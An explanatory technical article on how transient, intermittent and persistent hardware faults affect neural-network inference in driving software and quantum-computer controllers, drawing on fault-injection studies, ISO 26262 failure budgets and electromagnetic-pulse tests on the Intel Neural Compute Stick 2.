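# Intermittent and timing-dependent hardware faults in machine-learning inference that feeds a control system

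## From camera to brakes: the pipeline and the faults that enter it

Inference is one run of a trained neural network on one input, such as a camera image, and a hardware fault is a physical disturbance or defect in the chip that runs the network. For example, a neutron from a cosmic ray may flip a bit in a register, or a dip in the supply voltage may corrupt a multiplication. If the network sorts photographs, the worst result is a wrong label. If it feeds the planner and controller of a car, the wrong output arrives while the car is moving and earlier outputs are still in use, and a new image follows within a fraction of a second. The same bit flip may have no effect or contribute to a collision, depending largely on when it happens. Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately cause or imitate faults, usually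 in a simulator or on a laboratory bench.

### One image on its way to the brake pedal

Most self-driving software consists of modules that pass messages from one to the next. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the fault-injection tool DriveFI, describes five layers: sensor processing, perception, localization (working out where the car is), prediction, and planning with control. The documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving system, is detailed enough to trace one image through its pipeline.

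Suppose the image shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A neural network called the detector receives the pixels and outputs a list of objects, each with a class and a position. From one image to the next, a typical detector keeps only its weights, the numbers fixed in training, in memory.

The list goes to the tracker. According to the page for Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, its main purpose is to give each object an identity and estimate its velocity, which requires more than one image. It matches new detections to known objects and updates each object with an extended Kalman filter, which combines the position predicted from past motion with the newly measured one. A track has a default lifetime of 1.0 second, so one failed detection does not remove a pedestrian from the list.

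Next, the prediction module receives the tracked objects and a road map and computes where each object may go. It also stores a time series of positions and speeds, which it uses to work out a vehicle's route and detect lane changes, according to the documentation page *map_based_prediction*.

Planning turns all this into a trajectory, a path with a speed at every point. The *Motion Velocity Smoother*, a planning module from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, normally starts each new speed plan from the speed and acceleration of the previous plan. It starts from the car's real speed only when that has drifted away from the planned speed. A plan computed from a wrong input can therefore affect the next plan. Autoware can also run a learned planner in place of the rule-based modules, and its inputs also include the tracked objects, according to the page for Autoware's *Planning* component.

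The controller receives the trajectory and computes a target steering angle and acceleration. For speed, Autoware uses a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. Code from CommonRoad, a research toolkit for automated driving, has the standard form:

u = K_p · e + K_i · Σ(e · Δt) + K_d · (e − e_prev) / Δt

Here u is the command, e is the gap between the desired and measured values, Δt is the length of a control cycle, and the three K's are fixed gains. The controller carries the running sum and the previous gap from one cycle to the next. If a corrupted speed reading makes the gap 5 m/s too large for one 30-millisecond cycle, the sum stays 0.15 m too large until later gaps of the opposite sign cancel the error. The last term jumps in the faulty cycle and in the opposite direction in the next.

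Autoware's *Control component design* describes two final steps. A command gate limits abnormal values, such as a sudden steering change. Then a converter uses a lookup table to turn the target deceleration into a brake-pedal value. Because the converter comes after the gate, the gate can't limit errors that start in the converter.

These modules run at different rates. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives rates observed in a tutorial set-up, which are not requirements. Detections reach the tracker, predictions reach the planner, and new trajectories come out 10 times a second. Control commands go out 33 times a second, and the car's estimated position reaches the planner 50 times a second. Autoware's *Task scheduling* explains that many modules run on a timer and take the newest message available, so one trajectory serves about three control cycles, even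 if it is wrong. The ratio is larger in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driving assistant. The *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* puts the camera and driving network at 20 cycles a second and the control loop at 100, so each network output serves five control cycles.

Jha and colleagues use the example of a car travelling on a highway at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) and running at 30 frames a second, where a frame means one camera image and the cycle that processes it. The car moves 33.5 / 30, or about 1.1 m, per frame. The table shows how far it travels during the other intervals at the same speed.

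| Interval | Duration | Distance at 33.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot control cycle | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| Autoware control cycle | 30 ms | 1.0 m |
| One frame at 30 per second | 33 ms | 1.1 m |
| One openpilot network output | 50 ms | 1.7 m |
| One Autoware trajectory | 100 ms | 3.4 m |
| One sensor cycle in the DriveFI simulations (7.5 per second) | 133 ms | 4.5 m |
| Default lifetime of an Autoware track | 1 s | 33.5 m |

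A clock cycle on the chip lasts about a nanosecond, in which the car travels about 30 nanometres. A brief fault ends before the car has moved any practical distance, but the car can travel metres while the system keeps using the wrong value.

### Faults, errors and how long each lasts

In the standard vocabulary, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the wrong part of the system's state, and a failure as the departure of the delivered output from correct service. In a driving computer, a particle strike is a fault and the bit it flips in a register is an error. If that error makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the detector has failed. The detector's failure is an external fault to the tracker, the next module, where it can cause new errors and failures. An error disappears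 if the program overwrites the value before using it or never uses it, and engineers call this masking. Failures can concern timing as well as content, so a correct brake command that arrives too late also counts as one.

A transient hardware fault happens once and passes. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in processors, describes the usual mechanism. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from the chip's packaging, release charge in the silicon that flips the state of a logic device but does no lasting damage. A permanent fault is always there, and its causes include manufacturing defects and wear. One common form is a "stuck-at" fault, where a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input.

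Intermittent faults come and go in the same piece of hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics processors, traces them to marginal timing, meaning that a circuit has so little slack that it gives wrong results at some voltages or clock frequencies but not others. Such a chip may pass a workshop test and then go wrong under load. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more loosely, for both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design bugs, whereas chip engineers commonly reserve it for faults that recur in the same hardware.

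A neural network's data fall into two broad groups, weights and activations, and how long an error lasts depends on which it affects. Activations are intermediate results that the chip computes afresh for every image, so a flipped activation is gone after one inference, though its effect may persist in the tracker or the controller. A flipped weight stays in memory, and every later inference uses it until something reloads the data. At 30 frames a second, that is 108,000 inferences in an hour of driving. This persistent error is easy to mistake for a permanent fault, but the fault that caused it was transient, and reloading the weight corrects it.

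Experiments reflect the difference between activation faults and weight faults. *AFarePart* (2025), on networks in small low-power devices, simulates the two separately. *RobustNCL* (2026), on brain-inspired networks that keep learning during use, flips random bits in the main memory that holds the weights and has a dedicated step to find and "cure" the anomalous ones.

Software state between these two extremes can also hold an error. A false track, a bad speed plan or an inflated controller sum lasts longer than one inference and may fade without a reload. In the DriveFI experiments, each hardware injection corrupted the result of a single instruction, yet Jha and colleagues recorded objects with the wrong class for up to eight frames in a row, or slightly over a second at 7.5 frames a second. Such cases were very rare, and the paper gives a rate of 0.02 percent for all misclassifications.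 That would be less than one of its 2,400 runs, so the rate presumably counts something smaller than a run. The eight-frame case is better read as evidence that such an error can happen than as a measure of how often it does.

### What the rest of the system notices

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, by Jha, Cui and colleagues, lists four possible outcomes of an injected fault: masking, silent data corruption, a hang and a crash. Processor exceptions reveal a crash, and a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a program is still running, reveals a hang. In either case, a backup system can then take over. Silent data corruption is a wrong output with no sign that anything failed, and the car acts on it. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on protecting language-model training, points out that users notice neither a masked fault nor a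 silent corruption, so the harmless and the dangerous outcome look alike from the outside.

In the DriveFI study, Jha and colleagues flipped one or two bits in the result of one graphics-processor instruction per run while NVIDIA's driving software controlled a simulated car. The throttle, brake or steering output silently changed in 1.9 percent of cases. The software crashed or hung in another 7.35 percent, and about three-fifths of those were crashes. The remaining cases, roughly nine-tenths, had no effect on the commands. These percentages cover only faults that had already corrupted a live result, so they don't show how often such faults occur on the road.

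The main defence against flips in stored data is error-correcting code (ECC) memory. When the memory writes a block of data, it computes a few check bits and stores them alongside. When it reads the block, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A common scheme, single error correction, double error detection (SECDED), uses 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches gives its position and the hardware flips it back. If two have flipped, the hardware detects the error but cannot locate it, and the usual response is to stop the program so that it doesn't continue with corrupted data.

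ECC checks whether the data read from memory matches the data written to it. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with valid check bits. ECC therefore doesn't protect the arithmetic units or the latches, small storage cells that hold values between steps of a calculation. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, observe that latches become the weak point once all the buffers are protected. The DriveFI study counts the processor's register file as protected, but the later paper by Jha and colleagues on temporal data diversity counts it among the parts where faults can occur.

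Saxena (2021), in the NVIDIA slides *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, reports neutron-beam tests equivalent to 2,000 years of natural exposure. The tests found a high rate of silent corruption in object-detection networks with ECC off, and none with ECC on for both main memory and on-chip memory. Saxena adds that ECC and simpler parity checks miss some permanent faults, and calls for structural tests to catch them when the driver turns the key and periodic tests during the drive. The periodic tests have to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a hazard if no safety mechanism acts.

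### A budget of ten failures in a billion hours

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, limits a chip's residual failure rate, which counts the failures that get past its safeguards. The limit depends on the function's automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The rate must stay below 10 FIT for level D and below 100 FIT for levels B and C. One FIT, short for "failure in time", is one failure per billion hours of operation, so 10 FIT means one failure per chip in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. A million cars each driven an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so at 10 FIT the fleet would have three or four such failures annually.

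Saxena compares the 10 FIT limit with the rate of fatal crashes in the US, which in 2015 was between 283 and 566 per billion hours of driving. He gives a raw rate of transient hardware faults in the tens of thousands of FIT, so masking and protection together must leave no more than about one fault in a thousand. Level D also requires safety mechanisms to cover 99 percent of transient faults and 99 percent of permanent ones. Li and colleagues point out that the 10 FIT budget covers the whole chip, so the part that runs the neural network should use only a fraction of it, because that part takes up only a fraction of the chip's area.

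The beam tests support the claim that ECC removes most silent corruption from transient faults, but they cannot by themselves show that a chip meets level D. Their two thousand years of exposure equal 17.5 million hours. When a test produces no events, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate at three divided by the exposure. Here that is about 170 FIT, which is above the level D limit even if ECC was on for every hour.

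The budget is also an average over all hours of operation, so a wrong output counts the same on an empty road as it does two seconds before a pedestrian crossing.

### Separate images and a moving car

Much of what researchers know about faults in neural networks comes from open-loop tests, in which the output has no influence on the next input. Li and colleagues, for example, flipped one bit during one inference and compared the top-ranked label with the fault-free one. They repeated this 3,000 times for each hardware component, starting with a clean network each time. In their survey of this and later studies, the chance that one low-level error changes an image classifier's output ranges from about 0.1 to 1.6 percent. For two networks that compute driving outputs from road images, it was about 0.1 percent. The studies injected errors at different levels of the hardware and used different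 number formats, so the figures give a rough range but can't be used for ranking.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, while flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005. Li and colleagues found that flips in the high exponent bits are likely to change the label and flips in the fraction are not.

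Such probabilities are useful for the failure budget. For example, if the raw rate were 20,000 FIT and each fault had a 0.3 percent chance of changing the output, 60 FIT would remain before any protection, six times the level D limit. But these probabilities do not show how the car will behave. If 10 of 1,000 frames are wrong, accuracy is 99 percent whether the ten are scattered over the drive or consecutive. The car travels 1.1 m before a correct frame replaces a scattered wrong one, but if all ten are consecutive, the planner has wrong detections for a third of a second, during which the car travels 11 m.

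A closed-loop test feeds the system's actions back into its next inputs, usually by running the whole driving software in a simulator. Faults can prove less or more harmful in such a test than in an open-loop one. Jha and colleagues note that earlier open-loop work reported silent corruption in as many as 20 percent of injections into perception networks. In their closed-loop runs, 1.9 percent of faults reached the commands and none led to a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. New sensor data, the tracker and the smoothing in the controller absorbed the rest. However, their later paper describes how wrong commands over one or more time steps may accumulate until they change the car's motion enough to cause an accident, which a test that resets after each image cannot detect.

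Closed-loop evidence is limited because the experiments are slow. Each DriveFI hardware run took about five minutes, and the experiment covered only three highway scenarios, with 800 runs each. None of the 2,400 runs produced a hazard, but by the same rule of thumb as before, the true rate could still be as high as one hazard in every 800 faults of the kind injected.

A fault's effect on a vehicle depends on which computation was running, whether the fault changed stored data, how many frames were wrong, and what the vehicle was doing. In two of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, an error in a late layer was more likely to change the output than one in an early layer, because fewer layers remained to weaken it. If the fault changed stored data, the next frame starts with the error still present. Saxena works with a tolerance of three lost frames, which is 100 milliseconds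 at 30 frames a second. In Saxena's slides, detection accuracy counts in full for traffic lights and for objects in or near the planned path, and not at all for distant objects outside it.

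## Which layer is running when the fault strikes: classifiers in a quantum-computer controller

A simple processor runs a neural network's layers one after another, so the timing of a brief fault determines which layer it hits. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Machine Learning-based Quantum Computer Readout Error Correction*, Etim and Szefer (2025) tested how much the choice of layer matters by disturbing a small processor during one layer at a time. Their two networks are designed for a quantum computer's controller, the ordinary electronics that operate the quantum chip. One network determines measurement results and the other chooses corrections for errors. The controller acts on each output immediately, and its actions affect what it measures next.

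### Reading five qubits and correcting their errors

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1. In a superconducting machine, the controller sends a microwave pulse to a resonator next to the qubit, and the phase of the returning pulse depends on the qubit's state. The controller has to classify this noisy signal, which lasts about a microsecond, as 0 or 1. *Scaling Qubit Readout with Hardware Efficient Machine Learning Architectures* (Maurya, Mude and colleagues, 2022) puts typical readout errors at 1 to 10 percent. A qubit may fall from 1 to 0 during the measurement, and qubits that share a line disturb each other's signals.

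The HERQULES classifier reads five qubits on one line. For each qubit, one filter separates 0 from 1 and a second detects a fall from 1 to 0 partway through. A small neural network takes the ten filter outputs and scores all 32 possible results, from 00000 to 11111. The classifier reads four of the qubits correctly 96 to 99 percent of the time. It reads the second qubit correctly only 75 percent of the time, because the experimental set-up barely separated that qubit's two states. If the errors are independent, all five bits are right about 68 percent of the time.

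The second network is a decoder for the surface code. Physical qubits make too many errors for long computations, so this code spreads one "logical" qubit over a square grid of physical ones. The controller measures parity checks on small groups of neighbouring qubits, because reading the qubits directly would destroy the stored information. A flipped qubit violates the checks around it, and the decoder must infer which qubits flipped from the list of check results, called the syndrome. Several error patterns can give the same syndrome, so a wrong guess can satisfy every check and still change the logical qubit. The checks themselves are also sometimes wrong.

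Sweke, Kesselring and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Decoders for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, trained such a decoder by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each possible action. For a grid of 5 by 5 qubits, the network receives five successive syndromes and a list of the flips it has already chosen. If only one kind of flip can occur, it can flip any of the 25 qubits or request a new syndrome, which gives 26 actions. For more general noise it has 51, because each qubit may need either of two kinds of flip. The controller picks the action with the highest estimated reward, adds it to the list and runs the network again, until the network requests a new syndrome or repeats a flip.

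### Disturbing one layer at a time

Etim and Szefer ran HERQULES on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer, and briefly disturbed its supply voltage. The program signaled the start of each layer, so the researchers could match each disturbance to a layer. An automated search for the most damaging disturbances tried each candidate 96 times, three times for each of the 32 possible results. The microcontroller restarted before every attempt so that errors wouldn't carry over.

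The table gives the worst case the search found in each layer. A dense layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products, and a ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero. The shares of running time follow from the cycle counts in the study.

| Layer | Share of running time | Wrong outputs in 96 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 11% | 13 | 14% |
| First ReLU | 1% | 27 | 28% |
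| Second dense layer | 18% | 5 | 5% |
| Second ReLU | 3% | 7 | 7% |
| Output layer | 66% | 4 | 4% |

Disturbing the first two layers caused the most wrong outputs, while the counts for the last three are too close to rank. All five counts come from a search for damaging disturbances, so an average disturbance would do less harm. The counts presumably leave out the classifier's own mistakes, because a network that misreads about a third of all five-bit strings without any disturbance would be very unlikely to produce only 4 wrong outputs in 96.

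For one input, Etim and Szefer show which bits changed. The correct reading was 10010. Without a fault, the classifier gave this answer about 75 percent of the time, and it often got the noisy second qubit wrong and gave 10000. Faults in either of the first two layers reduced the correct share to about 60 percent, and faults in the last three reduced it much less. When the fault hit the first ReLU, almost 20 percent of the outputs were 00001, which is wrong in three of the five bits. The faults therefore produced some wrong answers more often than others, but forcing the output to a value chosen in advance proved much harder.

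The HERQULES classifier doesn't fit one of the paper's explanations, that early, wide layers with long chains of multiplications are exposed for longer. It gets wider towards the output, with 10 inputs followed by layers of 10, 20 and 32 values. Its dense layers therefore need 100, 200 and 640 multiplications, and their measured running times are in roughly that proportion. The first ReLU has the highest rate, although it does no multiplication and takes 1 percent of the run.

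The paper's other explanation, that later layers amplify an early error, fits better. Each of the first ReLU's 10 outputs enters all 20 sums of the next dense layer, and each of those results enters all 32 scores. An error in one sum of the output layer, however, changes only one score.

### Why the decoder repeats one action

Etim and Szefer disturbed the decoder's first convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the grid, and its second fully connected layer. Without faults, the decoder chose the expected action for every test input. A single disturbance in either layer cut this accuracy to as low as 21.57 percent, with the choices concentrated on one action. In the design by Sweke and colleagues, the second fully connected layer is the output layer, so a late fault was also very harmful here. Etim and Szefer left the decoder's other layers to future work.

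A decoder at the 100 percent baseline can still leave some quantum errors uncorrected. Under the more general noise, Sweke and colleagues found that their decoder made the logical qubit last longer than a single unprotected qubit only when error rates were below about 1.1 percent.

A software test suggested that the repeated action came from non-finite values, the floating-point codes for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). When Etim and Szefer put these values into the first convolutional layer, the decoder collapsed in the same way. A flipped exponent bit can make a value so large that the next multiplication overflows to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity or multiplying it by zero gives NaN, and any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN.

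Suppose one value leaving the first convolutional layer is infinite. In the architecture of Sweke and colleagues, it can enter 128 sums in the second layer, because each of 32 filters covers it at four positions. Each sum becomes plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of the weight. The usual ReLU after the layer sets the negative infinities to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. In the third layer, positive and negative weights turn these into infinities of both signs, and a sum that contains both is NaN. The fully connected layer combines all the values it receives, so NaN enters every sum there and then every action score.

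A ReLU can turn NaN into zero or pass it on, depending on how the programmer wrote it. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so code that keeps a value only if it is greater than zero turns NaN into zero, while code that replaces a value with zero only if it is less than zero passes NaN on.

The same rule explains why the classifier keeps choosing the same action. To find the highest score, a typical program starts with the first action and replaces it whenever a later score is greater. If all the scores are NaN, every comparison fails and the program returns the first action, regardless of the syndrome. Etim and Szefer describe the repeated choice as a low-numbered action, which fits this explanation. They also found that checking for non-finite values between layers catches the main failure in the first convolutional layer with little overhead. The software test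 covers only that layer, so the collapse after faults in the fully connected layer could have a different cause.

A decoder that always gives the same answer is right whenever that answer is the expected one, so the 21.57 percent figure does not mean that the decoder still worked a fifth of the time.

### From one wrong output to many rounds

The measurements end at the networks' outputs because the test bench had no quantum processor. Etim and Szefer argue that a decoder that ignores the syndrome no longer protects the logical qubit, and they leave the resulting logical error rate to future work.

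Suppose such a decoder, running in the simulation by Sweke and colleagues, always chooses to flip the same qubit. The first flip puts an error on a healthy qubit. On the next run, the decoder chooses the same flip again, and the simulation applies it, which cancels the first. The repetition also triggers a new syndrome and clears the list of past flips, so the cycle repeats. If a controller instead treated the repetition only as a request for a new syndrome, without applying the second flip, each round would leave one unwanted flip, and the qubit would alternate between wrong and right.

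In both versions the decoder leaves the real errors uncorrected. If each of the 25 qubits has a 1 percent chance of an error per round, an average of 0.25 errors occur per round, and the expected total reaches three after 12 rounds. The 5-by-5 code is guaranteed to recover only when at most two qubits are wrong. Sweke and colleagues state that wrong actions let errors accumulate until later operations on the logical qubit will probably fail.

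This build-up requires a wrong output in every round. After a single transient fault, the unwanted flip appears in the next syndrome like any other error, and a correctly working decoder can undo it. Etim and Szefer applied a new disturbance in each attempt, so their "repeated" action means that separate attempts produced the same answer. A long run of wrong corrections would require repeated faults or an error that outlasts the inference, which the next section covers.

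A short fault can also have a long effect if it strikes during calibration. A controller can prepare known states, record how often the readout gets them wrong, and use these error rates to correct later results. Suppose a qubit's readout is perfect except that faults during calibration turn 20 percent of its 1s into 0s. The controller calculates that it detects only 80 percent of the 1s, so it divides later counts of 1s by 0.8. If a fault-free computation then gives 1 in 50 percent of its runs, the correction raises the figure to 50 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent, and this bias lasts until the next calibration. Etim and Szefer argue that biased readout could corrupt calibration in a way that persists after an attack, but they did not measure this.

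### Reuse of errors in systolic arrays

An attacker can choose the moment of a fault, whereas accidental faults occur at random. Two recent studies simulated such faults, clock cycle by clock cycle, in systolic arrays, the grids of simple units that many AI chips use. In each cycle, a unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and passes data to its neighbours.

In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated an 8-by-8 array of units in which weights travel from left to right. A weight corrupted in the first column can take part in eight multiplications, but one corrupted in the last column can take part in only one. Multiplying by zero masks the error. If each activation independently had a 50 percent chance of being zero, an error in the last column would vanish half the time, while an error in the first column would vanish only if all eight activations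 were zero, about 0.4 percent of the time (0.5⁸). In the simulation, too, weight errors in the first columns were the most likely to reach the layer's output.

Control signals in this array travel downwards. A flip in one of them can make a unit overwrite its running sum with the sum from the unit above, and the wrong signal then does the same to every unit below. Errors are therefore more harmful the higher the row they start in, even when the array is computing the network's last layer.

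Across ten image classifiers, Tonetto and colleagues found that an average of 0.55 percent of circuit-level faults changed the top label (range 0.11 to 1.00 percent). Flipping bits directly in the software's variables gave 2.98 percent, about five times as much, because that method doesn't account for faults that the hardware masks before they reach the software.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on how long the register holds its value. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in random registers of a systolic array at random cycles. The most vulnerable registers were the accumulators, which collect the sums of each column over many cycles. They are also 32 bits wide, so one flip can change a sum by more than a billion, compared with at most 128 in an 8-bit register.

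The share of accumulator faults that changed the label peaked at 25 percent in a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. It peaked at about 2.5 percent on the same digits in LeNet, a small convolutional network, and at 30 percent in a version of LeNet that classifies small colour photographs. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the higher peak on photographs mainly to the network's lower accuracy, 70.8 percent compared with 98.6 percent on the digits, which leaves less margin for error.

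Reuse spreads early errors, but normalization layers, which scale down unusually large values, can weaken them. Both classifiers in which Li and colleagues found late errors more harmful have such layers. In a third network, which has no normalization, errors were about equally harmful in every layer. HERQULES also lacks normalization, so one thing that could weaken early errors is missing, but the third network's result suggests that this lack alone does not make early errors more harmful than late ones.

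### Weighting each error by its chance of occurring

For accidental faults, the harm that an error does in a given variable has to be combined with the chance that a fault hits that variable. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, do this with a measure they call resiliency accuracy (RA):

RA = Σ p(j) · A(j)

Here A(j) is the network's accuracy when variable j contains an error, and p(j) is the probability that a transient fault hits j, given that one fault occurs. If a fault is equally likely to hit any register in any clock cycle, p(j) is the fraction of all register-cycle pairs that j occupies. In a fully used chip, this equals the share of running time spent on j's layer, times the share of registers that hold j's type of variable, divided by the number of variables of that type in the layer.

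This example covers only faults in the registers that hold the weights of a two-layer network. The first layer is small but reuses its weights many times, as convolutional layers do.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 100 | 900 |
| Share of running time | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the fault hits a given weight | 0.9% | 0.011% |
| Accuracy after an error in one weight | 70% | 95% |

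Common software tools pick every weight equally often, so they would report 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 95 = 92.5 percent. But a fault is 81 times as likely to hit a given weight in layer 1 as one in layer 2, and accounting for this difference in exposure gives 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 95 = 72.5 percent.

Real networks have differences of this size. Tyagi and colleagues found that in the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth. Their method's estimates of RA for two image classifiers were within 0.7 and 1.6 percent of the values from circuit-level simulations.

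By this measure, a transient fault lowers the accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet by 11.4 percent, while a common software tool estimates 0.7 percent. Most of the gap comes from faults in the control registers that direct data around the chip. These faults usually crash the chip, which Tyagi and colleagues count as zero accuracy. The result seems to contradict Tonetto and colleagues, whose software test was too pessimistic, but they simulated only the array itself.

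Multiplying each HERQULES layer's rate of wrong outputs by its share of the running time, as before, gives 2.8 percent for the output layer, 1.5 for the first dense layer, 1.0 for the second, 0.4 for the first ReLU and 0.2 for the second. If faults struck at random moments, nearly half of the wrong outputs would therefore come from faults in the output layer, even though it had the lowest rate when hit. The calculation is only illustrative, because the rates come from the most damaging disturbances that Etim and Szefer could find and may not hold throughout a layer.

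The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a layer's position. The output layer of HERQULES is the last, the widest and the slowest, so any of these properties could explain its low rate. Separating their effects would require testing networks with equal-sized layers in different positions, or with the same layers in a different order.

The hardware also differs, because Maurya and colleagues designed HERQULES for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable logic that many quantum-computer controllers already contain. An FPGA can perform many multiplications at once, so a voltage dip could corrupt several of them together, and each layer's share of the running time would differ from that on a microcontroller. The rates from the microcontroller therefore can't serve as estimates for a production controller. Researchers can, however, study a deployed design at circuit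 level, as *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) does for the network hardware in the trigger of Belle II, a particle-physics experiment. The trigger selects in real time which collisions to record.

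## Pulses before and during inference: the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

The restarts in Etim and Szefer's experiment ruled out persistent errors, but an accelerator in a car or robot usually loads its network once and then runs it for hours. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) measured how often one brief disturbance leaves a persistent error in a commercial accelerator, and tested whether the accelerator has to be computing at the time.

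The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a neural-network accelerator the size of a USB stick. Its chip, the Myriad X, has 16 vector processors for the arithmetic, a few small control processors and on-chip memory for intermediate results. A host computer sends the network to the stick over USB, then sends images and receives a score for each class. The host has no published way to read the loaded weights back. Intel took the last orders in February 2022 and supports the stick only on the 2022.3 track of its OpenVINO software.

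### One pulse and 512 images

Kučerák and colleagues removed the stick's case and held a 1 mm wide coil 0.25 mm above the chip's package. A pulse generator charged to 348 volts drove the coil for 160 nanoseconds, which induced currents in the chip's wiring. Such currents can flip stored bits or briefly disrupt the logic.

Before each trial, the host reloaded the network and classified one known image to confirm that loading had worked. It then ran 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, one at a time. The coil fired once, either one second before or one second after this run began. The three networks tested are common image classifiers. Without a pulse, ResNet-18 classified 72.1 percent of the photographs correctly, ResNet-50 78.1 percent and VGG-11 70.9 percent.

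"During inference" here means during the run of 512 images. The commands to fire the coil and to start the run took separate routes through the software of two computers, so the timing was uncertain by milliseconds. A pulse could land in any layer or between two images, so the experiment can't show layer effects like those in the quantum-computer controller.

The study sorts the trials into four outcomes:

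- Unchanged: accuracy stays within 1 percentage point of normal.
- Small deviation: accuracy differs from normal by 1 to 50 points.
- Lasting collapse: accuracy drops by more than 50 points and stays down until the host reloads the network.
- Device failure: the stick returns no valid result in time, and the host has to switch its USB power off and on.

Each row of the table covers 256 trials.

| Network | Pulse | Unchanged | Small deviation | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
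|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Before the run | 175 | 0 | 47 (18%) | 34 (13%) |
| ResNet-18 | During the run | 146 | 1 | 61 (24%) | 48 (19%) |
| ResNet-50 | Before the run | 138 | 0 | 68 (27%) | 50 (20%) |
| ResNet-50 | During the run | 122 | 7 | 79 (31%) | 48 (19%) |
| VGG-11 | Before the run | 91 | 60 | 75 (29%) | 30 (12%) |
| VGG-11 | During the run | 64 | 41 | 48 (19%) | 103 (40%) |

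These rates are high because the researchers first ran about 16,000 search trials with different positions, heights and voltages, then picked a setting that often changed the accuracy and seldom made the device fail. The percentages apply to pulses at that setting and don't measure how often natural faults occur.

### Lasting collapse in an idle chip

Pulses caused a lasting collapse in 18 to 31 percent of trials, and overall the rate was almost the same whether they came before or during inference. Across the three networks, 188 of 768 pulses during inference caused a collapse, compared with 190 of 768 before it.

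In the trials with the earlier pulse, the stick was idle and the network had already passed its check on the known image when the pulse arrived. There were no activations to corrupt, so the pulse must have changed something that the chip keeps between inferences. A system that checks the network only at load time would have missed the fault and acted on corrupted answers from the first photograph onwards.

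The result also matters for a system that processes images continuously. If an accelerator needs 20 of the 33 milliseconds between frames, it is idle for about 40 percent of the drive. A disturbance during that idle time cannot corrupt activations, because the chip is not computing any, but it can still corrupt the loaded network.

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5 percent for the rest of the run. The stick kept returning results, and the software reported no error. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy in every case without a power cycle, so the pulse had not damaged the chip.

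The researchers did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses to show how often accuracy collapses for other reasons, such as overheating. A scan with pulses fired at random positions before the run partly fills this gap, since only 3 of its 2,750 trials, or about 0.1 percent, ended in a clear collapse. Other causes should have been about as common in that scan, so they are unlikely to explain collapse rates of 18 percent or more. The results were also repeatable. At a different setting, 64 trials on each of two days gave ten collapses and one device failure both times.

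All the trials used a single stick, and another unit might have sensitive spots in different places or respond at different voltages. The test had no planner or controller, and the photographs were unrelated to one another, so the experiment shows how long the outputs stay wrong but not what a vehicle would do with them.

### What the timing changed

The largest effect of timing was on VGG-11. Its device failures fell from 40 percent of trials with a pulse during the run to 12 percent with a pulse before it, while small deviations and collapses both became more common. This looks as if the idle chip were more prone to silent errors. But a device failure ends the trial, so nobody can tell whether the outputs would also have been wrong. Leaving out the device failures gives a different picture:

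| VGG-11 trials without device failure | Unchanged | Small deviation | Lasting collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse before the run (226 trials) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Pulse during the run (153 trials) | 42% | 27% | 31% |

For this network, the timing of the pulses seems to have mainly affected whether the stick kept running. That would still matter to a control system, because the host can notice a device failure. Silent errors (small deviations and collapses combined) followed 35 percent of pulses during inference and 53 percent of those before it.

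Kučerák and colleagues suggest that an idle chip has less control and scheduling activity for a pulse to disrupt, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, it is unclear why ResNet-50 failed equally often at both timings. ResNet-18 failed less often with the earlier pulse, 34 times compared with 48, but the difference could be due to chance.

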